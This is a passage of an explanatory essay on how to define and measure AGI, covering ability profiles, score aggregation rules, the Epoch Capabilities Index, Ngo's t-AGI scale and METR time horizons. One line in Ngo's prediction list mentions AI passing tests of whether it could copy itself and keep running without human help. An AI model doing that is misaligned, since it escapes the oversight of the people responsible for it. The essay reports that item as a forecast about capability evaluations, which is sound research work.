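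Burnell and colleagues treat reading as a kind of perception, writing as a kind of generation, and scientific knowledge as part of memory, and their list has no separate faculty for mathematics or literacy. This could change a model's profile, because GPT-5 earned 20 of its 57 points from mathematics, reading and writing. Social cognition is a separate faculty on the list, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues test social skills within other abilities, such as recognizing emotions in faces as part of vision. Burnell and colleagues would measure speed across all ten faculties rather than as a faculty itself, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

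The larger difference is in how they compare AI with people. Burnell and colleagues list the AGI score among earlier efforts that they say cover too little of human cognition and lack robust human comparisons. They would give people and AI systems the same tasks with the same instructions and tools, keep the questions private, and have an independent party check the results. Their human sample would be adults with at least an upper secondary education, which is probably a lower bar than "well-educated".

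This method seems better, but it needs tests that don't exist yet for several faculties. When Burnell and colleagues announced the framework, Google opened a public competition to design tests for five of those faculties. Hendrycks and colleagues used rougher comparisons, but they have scored real models.

### Does the human pattern hold for AI?

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory describes how abilities correlate among people, and these correlations may not hold among AI systems. Krakauer looked for them by treating language models as the test takers. Across 19 models and five tests, a single factor explained 90% of the variation in scores, far more than in people, partly because newer models are better at nearly everything. After Krakauer removed the trend over time, the factor explained 77%.

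The groupings beneath the general factor differed from those Hendrycks and colleagues use. Arithmetic word problems were grouped with writing code, and competition mathematics with advanced science questions, whereas the AGI score puts both kinds of mathematics under one ability. However, the analysis covered only 19 models, and the link between competition mathematics and science almost disappeared among those released in mid-2024. None of the five tests involved hearing or memory between sessions, so the strong general factor doesn't mean that one number can summarize a profile like GPT-5's.

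Hendrycks and colleagues accept that human correlations may not carry over to AI, and they don't treat the matrices as a measure of a model's overall intelligence. On this view, the theory only supplies a list of things people can do. That is arguably enough for a definition that compares AI with people, since the list only has to be right about people. But psychologists can learn a lot about a person from a short test because human abilities are correlated. Without those correlations, a model's score is little help in predicting how it will do on untested tasks.

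A test may also measure something different in a machine than in a person. Khoja and Hiscott report that the best models score 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's matrices when they get the puzzles in words instead of pictures. An engineer found that enlarging a set of visual puzzles, without changing their logic, made models much worse at them. A test that measures reasoning in people with good eyesight can therefore largely measure vision in a model. Using both formats, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, separates reasoning from vision fairly well.

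Memorization is harder to deal with. A student who gets a top grade in chemistry probably understands some chemistry, but a model with the same grade may have trained on nearly identical questions. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording questions, and they keep their own matrices private. These steps help against copied answers but don't address the conclusion of the psychologists David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, cited by Krakauer, that models' test results show achievement (what they have learned) rather than intelligence. Tests that require learning something new are better evidence on that point. They include the storage tests, on which GPT-5 scored zero.

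### What the total leaves out

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that scored 90% on speed would get nine points even if it couldn't store memories, and Reynolds doubts that such a system could be generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights because they don't know which abilities matter most in AI. They agree that a system with a total of 90% and no memory storage would be severely impaired, so they recommend publishing the whole profile with the total.

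The weights affect how close a system appears to be to 100%, but not whether it gets there, since that takes full marks on every ability. For instance, three of the ten abilities concern memory. If they were combined into one and the resulting eight abilities had equal weight, GPT-5 would score about 65% instead of 57%, with no change in what it can do. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) offers an alternative to the plain average.

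A high total doesn't necessarily make a system economically useful either. Planning is worth one point, the same as drawing circles quickly with a virtual mouse. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also points out that the definition doesn't specify whether doing a task when prompted is enough, so a system might score 100% without being able to run a project on its own initiative.

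Hendrycks and colleagues say their score measures human-level cognition and doesn't directly predict automation. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. They also put AI that could engineer a pandemic in its own category, which might arrive before or after AGI. Burnell and colleagues likewise say that cognitive tests can't replace trials of a system in the work it will do. A company that wants to know whether AI can do its bookkeeping would learn more from testing it on a month of real accounts than from either profile.

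## Rules for turning an uneven profile into one score or level

Ana, Ben and Chloe, the three invented forecasters, disagreed about when AGI had arrived because they used different aggregation rules, which turn a capability profile into one score or level. Aggregation rules differ mainly in how much compensation they allow, meaning how far strength in one area can make up for weakness in another.

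### The main rules

Suppose a system has scores s₁ to sₙ, each between 0 and 100, on n abilities with weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to 1.

The weighted arithmetic mean is the familiar average, which Ana used with equal weights:

A = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Hendrycks and colleagues used this rule with ten weights of 0.1. The geometric mean multiplies the scores instead, after raising each to the power of its weight:

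G = s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ × … × sₙ^wₙ

Both belong to a family called power means, which have an adjustable exponent, p:

M(p) = (w₁s₁^p + w₂s₂^p + … + wₙsₙ^p)^(1/p)

At p = 1 the generalized mean is the arithmetic mean, and as p approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, in which low scores count for even more. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score. When p is above 1, high scores count for more, so a jagged profile scores higher than an even one with the same arithmetic mean.

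Chloe used the minimum, which is the lowest of the scores. The quorum rule gives a system level L if it scores at least L on at least a share q of the tasks. Ben used this rule with L = 90 and q = 75%. Morris and colleagues also use a quorum rule for their general levels, but they specify q only as "most". The highest L that a system reaches on the required share of tasks can also serve as its score.

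### Two systems with the same average

| | Mathematics | Writing | Vision | Planning | Memory | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even system | 70 | 65 | 60 | 55 | 50 | 60 |
| Jagged system | 95 | 90 | 85 | 20 | 10 | 60 |

These two invented systems have the same plain average, but almost any other rule gives them different results. All the rules below use equal weights except the one marked "unequal", which gives 30% each to mathematics and writing, 20% to vision, and 10% each to planning and memory.

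| Rule | Even system | Jagged system | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 60.0 | 60.0 | Tie |
| Arithmetic mean, unequal weights | 63.0 | 75.5 | Jagged |
| Power mean, p = 2 | 60.4 | 70.5 | Jagged |
| Geometric mean | 59.6 | 42.9 | Even |
| Harmonic mean | 59.2 | 27.3 | Even |
| Minimum | 50 | 10 | Even |
| Quorum of three abilities in five | 60 | 85 | Jagged |
| Quorum of four abilities in five | 55 | 20 | Even |

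The even system scores between 50 and 63 under every rule, while the jagged one ranges from 10 to 85. The choice of rule therefore matters most for jagged systems, the kind of AI that exists now. The quorum rule is especially sensitive to its threshold. Changing it from "three in five" to "four in five" lowers the jagged system's score by 65 points and reverses the ranking.

If the jagged system's memory score falls slightly, then for each point lost it needs to gain one point in mathematics to keep the same arithmetic mean, 9.5 to keep the same geometric mean, and about 90 to keep the same harmonic mean. With equal weights, the rate for small changes is the ratio of the mathematics score to the memory score, raised to the power 1 − p. The system has only five points left to gain in mathematics, so under the harmonic mean it can make up for almost no loss in memory.

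The choice of mean can also reverse the ranking of real models. Fourati's *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* reproduces the scores of four models from 2025 on 17 benchmarks. GPT-5.1 has a higher arithmetic mean than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.2 against 56.5) but a lower geometric mean (39.7 against 42.3). One test of understanding computer screens is enough to explain the reversal, because GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% on it and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36.2%.

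### What a zero does to GPT-5's score

Hendrycks and colleagues published a profile of GPT-5 across ten abilities. If each ability is rescaled to run from 0 to 100, the arithmetic mean is 57. The model's zero for storing long-term memories lowers this mean by at most ten points. The geometric mean is 0, and would be 0 even if the model had full marks for everything else.

The next table shows what would happen if GPT-5 got a little better at storing memories and nothing else changed.

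| Memory storage | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 57.1 | 38.6 |
| 10 | 58.0 | 48.5 |
| 20 | 59.0 | 52.0 |

Raising the memory score from 0 to 1 adds nearly 39 points to the geometric mean, almost four times as much as raising it from 1 to 10. But a model that remembers one fact in a hundred is hardly more useful than one that remembers none, and one lucky guess could account for the difference. The geometric mean is therefore a poor choice when an ability's score is close to zero, even for someone who thinks memory is essential. It also gives GPT-4 and GPT-5 the same score, although GPT-5 is far better at most of the listed abilities.

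The arithmetic mean has the opposite fault, since a model's first point in memory counts no more than its hundredth in mathematics.

### Three tests for a rule

A reader would probably want a rule to have at least three properties. Improving one ability should never lower the score. Splitting a domain into two, such as vision into images and video, should not change the result, because the system has not changed. And the rule should make explicit how much strength in one ability can offset weakness in another.

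| Rule | Improvement never lowers the score | Splitting a domain changes nothing | Compensation is explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Passes | Passes if the parts share the original weight | Passes (the weights) |
| Geometric and other power means | Pass | Fail, unless the parts share the weight and have equal scores | Pass (the weights and p) |
| Minimum | Passes | Fails, unless the parts have equal scores | Passes (none allowed) |
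| Quorum | Passes | Fails, unless the parts share the weight and have equal scores | Partly passes |

Subtracting the standard deviation of the scores from their average is a natural way to penalize jaggedness, but it fails the first property, even though that property looks easy to satisfy. Under this rule, GPT-5 gets 57 − 31.3 = 25.7. If its general knowledge score rose from 90 to 100, the average would rise to 58, but the standard deviation would rise to 32.5, so the overall score would fall to 25.5.

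Splitting causes more trouble, because with equal weights, a domain divided in two gets twice the influence. One remedy is to divide the weight as well, which works for the arithmetic mean because a domain's score is already the weighted average of its parts, but it doesn't work for the geometric mean. GPT-5's 60 for hearing and speech consists of full marks for speech recognition, 67% for the quality of its voice, and zero for phonetics, rhythm and music. Fourati shows that the geometric mean of those parts is close to zero, so GPT-5 looks worse as the list of abilities gets finer. The minimum has the same problem. With the quorum rule, the jagged system scores at least 80 on three of its five abilities, but splitting planning into short-term and long-term planning would make that three of six.

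The quorum rule only partly passes the compensation test because q limits how many areas can be weak but not how weak they can be. Under "three in five", the jagged system would keep its score of 85 even if it could not plan or remember anything.

The quorum rule and the minimum are still safer than any average in one respect. They depend only on which scores are higher, so converting every score from percentiles to standard deviations can't change who passes. The same conversion reversed Ana's verdict when her scores were averaged. Geometric and harmonic means don't work on scores in standard deviations, because below-average scores are negative.

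### Averaging over degrees of compensation

Fourati objects to the plain average on the grounds that human abilities depend on one another and that the weakest part of a complex system often limits the whole. Reasoning depends on working memory, for example. But no single exponent seems satisfactory either. At p = 1 a score can hide a complete failure, and at p = −1 it can fall to almost nothing for a model that has improved in many ways. The coherence-based measure therefore averages the power mean over all exponents from −1 to 1:

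Coherence score = ½ × (area under the curve of M(p) from p = −1 to p = 1)

The even system gets about 60 and the jagged one about 43. Fourati applied the measure to the profiles published by Hendrycks and colleagues, using the higher of GPT-5's two totals:

| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

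At p = 0 the score is a geometric mean, which should be zero if any of its inputs is zero. GPT-5 scores 16 instead because the formula replaces every zero with one millionth to keep the calculation from breaking down. That 16 comes from using one millionth of full marks. One millionth of a percentage point would give about 10, so the figure is almost useless as a measure of GPT-5. The coherence score depends much less on the replacement value, and with a true zero it would be about 22 instead of 24.

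The measure is still extremely sensitive to weak spots. A system with full marks on nine abilities and a true zero on the tenth would score about 36, although its arithmetic mean would be 90. Fourati simulates a successor to GPT-5 whose only improvement is a rise in memory storage from 0 to 30. This raises the arithmetic mean by three points, to 61, but more than doubles the coherence score, to about 55. To extend a trend in this score, a forecaster would have to predict when the zeros will disappear, and past scores contain little information about that.

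Fourati supports the measure by comparing its scores with results on hard reasoning tests. Two versions of GPT-5 solved about 10% and 18% of the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to the model's score of 24 than to 58. GPT-4's score of 7 is close to its 6% on another test. This is weak support, because the percentage of puzzles a model solves depends on how hard the designers made them, and there is no reason for it to equal an average over human abilities.

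The range of exponents is also a choice. Averaging from 0 to 1 instead would give GPT-5 a score of about 46, nearly double. Fourati recommends publishing the arithmetic mean and the coherence score together. Publishing the full curve of M(p) would be even better because, unlike the average over the curve, it shows how the score changes with the degree of compensation.

### Weights estimated from data

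Each of these rules requires every system to have taken every test. In practice, developers and evaluators run different models on different benchmarks, and old benchmarks become too easy and no longer separate the best models. Raw averages would then be based on different tests for different models, so they wouldn't be comparable.

Item response theory was developed for exactly that situation in education. It is, as *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes it, a body of statistical techniques for learning the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions together. The usual model is a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S:

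Probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the slope. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. With a slope of 1, it is 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, 88% at two units and 95% at three.

Suppose Maya takes an easy exam and a hard one. Within each exam, the questions are equally difficult and have a slope of 1. She gets 88% on the easy exam and 50% on the hard one, so her ability is two units above the easy exam's difficulty and equal to the hard exam's. The hard exam must therefore be two units harder. Leo takes only the easy exam and Nora takes only the hard one, and both get 73%. Leo's ability is one unit above the easy exam's difficulty, while Nora's is three units above it. The model predicts that Leo would get 27% on the hard exam and that Nora would get 95% on the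 easy one. These comparisons and predictions depend on Maya because only she took both exams, and real analyses need many people who have taken both.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the same idea to AI. Most of them work at Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs. A computer searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced those scores:

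Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Unlike standard item response theory, this method uses a model's overall score on each benchmark rather than its answers to individual questions, which are often unavailable. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The slope determines how sharply a benchmark separates models near its difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, about 145. Raising a model's expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 more points of capability on ARC-AGI, an earlier set of visual puzzles, and about 35 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. If both tests are equally reliable, an ARC-AGI result therefore measures the capability of a model near that level more precisely and has more influence on the index.

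A formula of this kind fixes only the gaps between models, so somebody has to choose the units. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them. The index has no maximum and no true zero, so a score of 165 doesn't mean that a model is 10% more capable than GPT-5. No score corresponds to AGI, because the scale has no human reference point.

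According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a gain of 10 points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. That makes it an interval scale, but its equal intervals come from the choice of curve. Under the logistic formula, going from 50% to 73% on any one benchmark counts as the same gain as going from 88% to 95%. A different S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well but give different gaps.

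The leading score rose by 14 points a year from September 2024 to mid-2026, according to Epoch AI. As a rough guide, a two-point lead equals less than two months of progress at that rate. Such a lead can also easily be noise, since Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5, for example, has a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8.

The index does worse than a simple average on the three tests. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a benchmark into two similar ones would in effect double its weight. The exchange rate between benchmarks is not explicit either, because it depends on the estimated slopes and on how close each benchmark's difficulty is to the model's own level. A better result should normally raise a model's score, but new results for other models can also change it slightly, because Epoch AI recalculates everything together. Claude Fable 5.1 had 164 points in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads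 on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and 166 in Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

### What a single dimension discards

Ho and colleagues say that one number can't fully describe a model's capabilities, and that they chose it for simplicity. Their formula works fairly well, explaining about 81% of the variation in results on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But some of the errors have a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on one that involves images, while Google's models tended to show the reverse.

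Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to models' benchmark scores. This method finds the weighted sums of scores that capture as much of the variation as possible. The first component, which reflects general capability, captured about half of the variation. The second component was only borderline significant. It was high for models that are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The title calls it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's.

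Studies disagree on the number of dimensions. *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a study that found three factors in language models (reasoning, comprehension and language modeling) with another that found only one, and attributes such conflicts partly to tests that don't cover enough abilities.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large general component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding apparently didn't make its models exceptional at mathematics. In a contingent world, a rising index gives forecasters no reason to expect progress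 on abilities that nobody is testing or training.

For example, none of the 38 benchmarks used by Ho and colleagues appears to test whether a model can remember something days after learning it, so GPT-5's zero on that ability doesn't directly affect the index.

Epoch AI recovers some of the lost detail by calculating separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For the first two, it keeps the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes and re-estimates each model's capability from the relevant tests alone. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but trailed in software engineering, 164 to 167. A software company that chose by the overall index would have picked the weaker model for its work. But these indices can't show whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than at software, because the method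 scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains.

### The case for publishing no total

Ranking two systems doesn't require a total score when one is better at everything. Gemini 3 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on all 17 benchmarks that Fourati reproduces, so no rule that passes the improvement test could rank it lower. But GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are each better at some things, so their ranking depends on how much a lead in one ability counts against a deficit in another. Whoever will use the system should decide this, because an official total imposes one weighting on everyone, and a hospital and a game studio have no reason to weigh abilities the same way.

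A high total on the Epoch index, like a high AGI score, doesn't guarantee that a system is useful at work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of the index, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

The main objection to leaving out the total is that readers will produce one anyway. Given ten numbers and no summary, journalists will probably take the plain average, and companies will quote their best score. A published rule at least lets readers see how the total was calculated. Each number in a profile is also usually a total itself. GPT-5's score of 60 for hearing and speech, for example, includes three narrow abilities scored at zero. An evaluator who leaves out the overall total to avoid hiding such gaps therefore has to publish the scores for the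 narrow abilities too.

The argument is also weaker for long-run trends than for choosing a system. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so a profile of raw scores can't be used to track progress for long. Epoch AI had to combine many short-lived tests to put GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the same scale as the models of 2026. Forecasters who want a long series may have to accept the arbitrary units of such a combined score.

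## Defining AGI by how long a human expert would need

Time is a less arbitrary unit than a point on an index, because an hour is the same length in every field. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, used time to replace the single threshold for AGI with a continuous scale. He calls a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts get time t for each task.

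| t | Examples of tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Answering trivia, recognizing objects, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | Answering questions about a short text or video, looking up facts, blurring an image |
| 1 hour | Sitting exams, writing short articles, diagnosing patients, giving legal opinions |
| 1 day | Writing insightful essays, negotiating deals, developing apps, reviewing scientific papers |
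| 1 month | Founding a startup, supervising large projects, writing an operating system, making scientific discoveries |
| 1 year | Nearly everything |

The time limit applies only to the experts. Ngo suggests that the AI should in principle be limited to some share of the world's computing power, but he expects that an AI able to do a task at all will almost always need a negligible share. He compares AI with experts because most people have almost no experience with most tasks, so beating "most humans" at chess or coding means little.

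Read literally, the definition keeps the tasks fixed and varies how long the experts get. Oddly, an AI that writes a passable essay would then beat experts who had one second to write one. But this reading does put the levels in order, because experts generally do better with more time, so a system that beats them when they get an hour also beats them when they get a minute. Ngo's examples suggest instead that each t has its own tasks, the ones that take a person about that long. A system could then be a 1-hour AGI without being a 1-minute AGI.

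Ngo chose time because he thinks staying coherent over a long task is very hard, even for people. The longer a language model works, the further it gets from the situations in its training data. Training on long tasks also takes more computing power and more calendar time, so developers can collect less data. He stops at a year because people can almost always split longer projects, such as proving Fermat's Last Theorem, into parts that don't require understanding the whole.

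Ngo adds a second number to describe abilities beyond those of one person. A (t,n)-AGI beats any group of n people who work together on a task for time t. He typically thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would outperform all of humanity working together for a year.

### Predictions for 2025 and 2026

Ngo thought existing systems were 1-second AGIs, close to being 1-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from being 1-hour AGIs. He also listed things that he thought AI would more likely than not do by the end of 2025:

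- understand that it is a neural network and how its actions affect the world
- beat any individual at writing practical plans across many domains
- review papers better than most peer reviewers
- design, code and distribute whole apps, though not the most complex ones
- beat anyone at any computer task that takes a typical office worker ten minutes
- write award-winning short stories and publishable 50,000-word books
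- make coherent five-minute films
- pass a set of tests of whether it could copy itself and keep running without human help
- cooperate with other AI systems without any training to do so

He expected 5% of American adults to report several romantic or sexual interactions with a chatbot. He also expected the best people to still be better than AI at writing novels, pursuing a plan over several days, making scientific breakthroughs and doing typical manual work.

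On Manifold, a site where people bet play money on forecasts, the question *Will LLMs be better than typical white-collar workers on all computer tasks* resolved "no" in January 2026, so by that measure the ten-minute prediction failed. The standard was strict, because a single ordinary task that AI couldn't do would refute the prediction. Traders were more optimistic about peer review, giving *Neural nets will out-perform researchers on peer review by end of 2025* a 73% chance in August 2025. That November they gave only 29% to *Neural Nets will be able to design, code and distribute whole apps*, but that question required an app to attract about 100,000 users, so it tested commercial success as much as programming.

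In the comments on Ngo's post, Daniel Kokotajlo, who also worked at OpenAI, asked when AI would act coherently over several days. Ngo's "very haphazard" answer was that t might grow tenfold every 18 months, which would take six or seven years. That is hard to square with his estimate for 1-hour AGI, since growth at this rate from one second in 2023 would reach an hour only in about 2028. Kokotajlo expected growth to start slowly and then accelerate. He wrote down his own numbers next to his guess at Ngo's:

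| Year | Ngo, as Kokotajlo understood him | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 second | 5 seconds |
| 2024 | 5 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 2025 | 25 seconds | 100 seconds |
| 2026 | 100 seconds | 2,000 seconds (33 minutes) |
| 2027 | 500 seconds | Infinity ("singularity") |
| 2030 | 50,000 seconds (14 hours) | |

Kokotajlo thought that an AI that had mastered every 2,000-second task would need little more training to do much longer ones. He thought it would also automate much of AI research, which would speed up progress further.

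Nobody has measured t, so the outcome depends on what one uses in its place. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could do half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 4 hours 49 minutes. The uncertainty is large, but the estimate is about 170 times Kokotajlo's number for 2025 and nearly 700 times the one he attributed to Ngo. But Kokotajlo's numbers were for AI that can do "pretty much all relevant intellectual tasks" of a given length. By that standard, both guesses are consistent with an AI that fails some ten-minute computer tasks.

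Kokotajlo was probably right that growth would accelerate, at least in software. Tenfold growth every 18 months means doubling every 5.4 months. METR's long-run trend for software tasks was a doubling every six or seven months, but Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the 2025 doubling time at roughly three and a half months. In March 2026, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

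The evidence on automated research is mixed. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions a heavily redacted METR study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. But in June 2026 METR judged that Claude Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. If "pretty much all" tasks includes ones such as counting the steaming mugs in a picture, AI may not have reached the 2,000-second level, or even the 100-second level.

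### Cotra's horizon length

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had used a similar term for a different quantity. Her 2020 report on biological anchors estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, using comparisons with the human brain. One input was the "effective horizon length", which is how much experience a model needs, on average, to find out whether a small change to it made it better or worse. In simplified form:

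Training computation = computation per second of experience × horizon length in seconds × number of samples

A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback immediately, while one learning to run a company may not get any for months. If two models need the same number of samples, but one gets feedback after a second and the other after a million seconds (about 12 days), the second needs a million times as much experience.

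Horizon length describes how a model is trained, while Ngo's t describes how a finished system compares with people. A programming project might take a person a week, but developers can train a model on small pieces of it that a computer checks in seconds. A person might choose an investment in five minutes, but it can take years to learn whether the choice was good.

Kokotajlo disagreed with Cotra about how much this matters. He thought developers could train mostly on short tasks and then fine-tune on a few long ones. By his account, he expected training to take roughly 10²⁹ operations, while she and others expected roughly 10³⁶, ten million times as many. In *AI Timelines* (Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil, 2023), Kokotajlo's median for when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs was four years away, and Cotra's was 13.

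Progress in software supports Kokotajlo, but feedback on software also comes quickly. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, has driven gains in coding and mathematics and is harder to use where success is slow to confirm. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Cotra's concept may explain this gap between programming and evaluation design better than Ngo's, because designing an evaluation needn't take longer than a large programming task.

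### Expertise acquired before the clock starts

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes objected that an expert's quick answer may rest on decades of work. The physicist Edward Witten can respond to a question about string theory in a second, using intuitions built up over a career. Byrnes spent a month or two designing an unusual kind of lidar, a laser-based sensor, and could then list the consequences of any design change almost instantly. Both count as 1-second tasks under the definition, but Byrnes thought they were far beyond the AI of the time. He suggested that the human in the definition should start out knowing only what is written many times on the internet.

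Ngo replied that questions about one expert's private project are cherry-picked. He said a fairer task would be a month of new lidar research, which his framework already counts as a 1-month task. He added that GPT-4 probably knew many things about lidar in general that the expert didn't. Byrnes proposed asking Witten to choose a question that no AI could answer, but Ngo pointed out that an AI could equally choose a problem that no person could solve in a second.

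AI models also make quick judgments that draw on long preparation. Models like GPT-5.5 can answer about half of the questions that take people roughly three minutes, even when they can't write out their reasoning, according to *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Ngo's reply works for Witten but not so well for ordinary jobs. An accountant who has spent five years at a company can often explain an odd payment in a minute, while a newcomer might need a day. Questions like this make up a large part of most people's work. The definition doesn't specify which of the two counts as the expert, and t could be hundreds of times larger for the newcomer.

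### Long projects made of short ones

Summarizing a 10,000-page book might take a person a month, but ten people could summarize a thousand pages each. Byrnes expected AI to manage this soon, but thought a month of original lidar research would be "forever beyond" language models. Ngo accepted that AI won't master all one-month tasks at once, but he expected it to master them closer together in time than people would otherwise think. He also doubted that summarizing the book was so easy. An expert with a month would trace connections across the whole text, and Ngo thought AI would take much longer to beat the expert's summary than to write a passable one.

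METR avoids part of the problem by excluding work that people can trivially split into independent pieces. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks rather than a single 1,000-hour task.

But Ngo's claim that a 1-year AGI could do nearly everything depends on long projects being divisible. Somebody has to choose the parts, and for a proof like Andrew Wiles's of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took him about seven years, that may require understanding most of the problem. One commenter gave the harder example of becoming a surgeon, which takes more than a year and can't be split among a group because one person has to end up with the skill. An AI that could do every existing profession but couldn't learn a new one would still leave work for people. Ngo lists "becoming proficient in new fields" as a one-month task,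 but proficiency requires less than expertise does. This objection seems right, and it suggests that the scale should extend well beyond a year.

### Tasks that no person could finish

Nobody could factor a typical 300-digit number in a lifetime without a computer. An AI that can do it beats the experts whether they get a second or a year, so the task doesn't distinguish a 1-second AGI from a 1-year AGI. A system that couldn't plan an afternoon's activities would still get a very high t if the list included enough tasks like this.

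The best available reply is to count only tasks that experts can do given enough time, but we don't always know in advance which tasks those are. Mathematicians have worked on the Riemann hypothesis for more than a century and a half without knowing how long an expert would need to prove it. The (t,n) extension covers tasks that are too big for one person, but as a commenter noted, eight billion people can't really collaborate on something for a year. The extension is useful for thinking about superintelligence but not for testing it.

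### A month in software and a minute elsewhere

Another commenter asked how to classify a system that is a 1-second AGI at some tasks and a 1-day AGI at others. Someone other than Ngo replied that t depends on when the system reaches expert level at *most* tasks. Like any quorum rule, this one is sensitive to its threshold, which here is the share of tasks that counts as "most".

Suppose testers compare an AI system with human experts on ten kinds of task and, for each kind, find the longest time the experts can have and still do worse than the system. That time is a month for software and mathematics, a day for reports, legal research and translation, an hour for data analysis and scheduling, ten minutes for using unfamiliar websites, a minute for reading charts, and a second for counting objects in pictures.

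| Meaning of "most" | The system's t |
|---|---|
| At least 6 of 10 | 1 hour |
| At least 8 of 10 | 10 minutes |
| At least 9 of 10 | 1 minute |
| All 10 | 1 second |

None of these values reflects the system's ability to do a month of programming. The gaps in this example are invented, but real gaps are also wide. METR found that the tasks AI can do are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software. Ngo could fairly reply that a single t was never meant to replace a profile. However, he chose time mainly because he saw coherence over long periods as the bottleneck, and a system that fails at one-minute visual tasks has some other problem. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* raises a related doubt even within software, where tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two minutes.

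### Most tasks and most experts

*What is the t-AGI framework?* (2025) treats METR's doubling time as the time to get from a t-AGI to a 2t-AGI. METR's measurements can't support this, because they cover mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. There is no agreed list of cognitive tasks from which to draw a fair sample. A commenter on Ngo's post suggested having a language model generate one, but the choice of prompt would affect the result.

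No existing measurement covers "most experts" either. METR times skilled contractors with about five years of experience on average, and it uses only their successful attempts. It then checks whether an AI meets a fixed standard for each task, not whether the AI does better work than most experts given the same time. For short tasks, testers could make that comparison fairly cheaply. For a month-long task, they would have to hire experts for a month and find judges to compare the results. With ten experts on each of 100 such tasks, the experts' work alone would total more than 83 years.

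## Measuring the length of tasks AI can complete

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's method, which METR has since extended to longer tasks. The method's main result is a system's 50% time horizon, the length of time people need for tasks in the suite that the system is predicted to complete half the time. The method is far cheaper than hiring experts to compete with every new AI system, because it needs people only to find out how long each task takes, and any number of systems can then attempt it.

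### Choosing the tasks and timing people

The first suite had 170 tasks, of which 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. Another seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems rated at eight hours each. Kwa and colleagues wrote the other 66 as single steps that take between 1 and 30 seconds, so that even models released before 2023 could succeed at some of them.

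| Human time | Example from the suite |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
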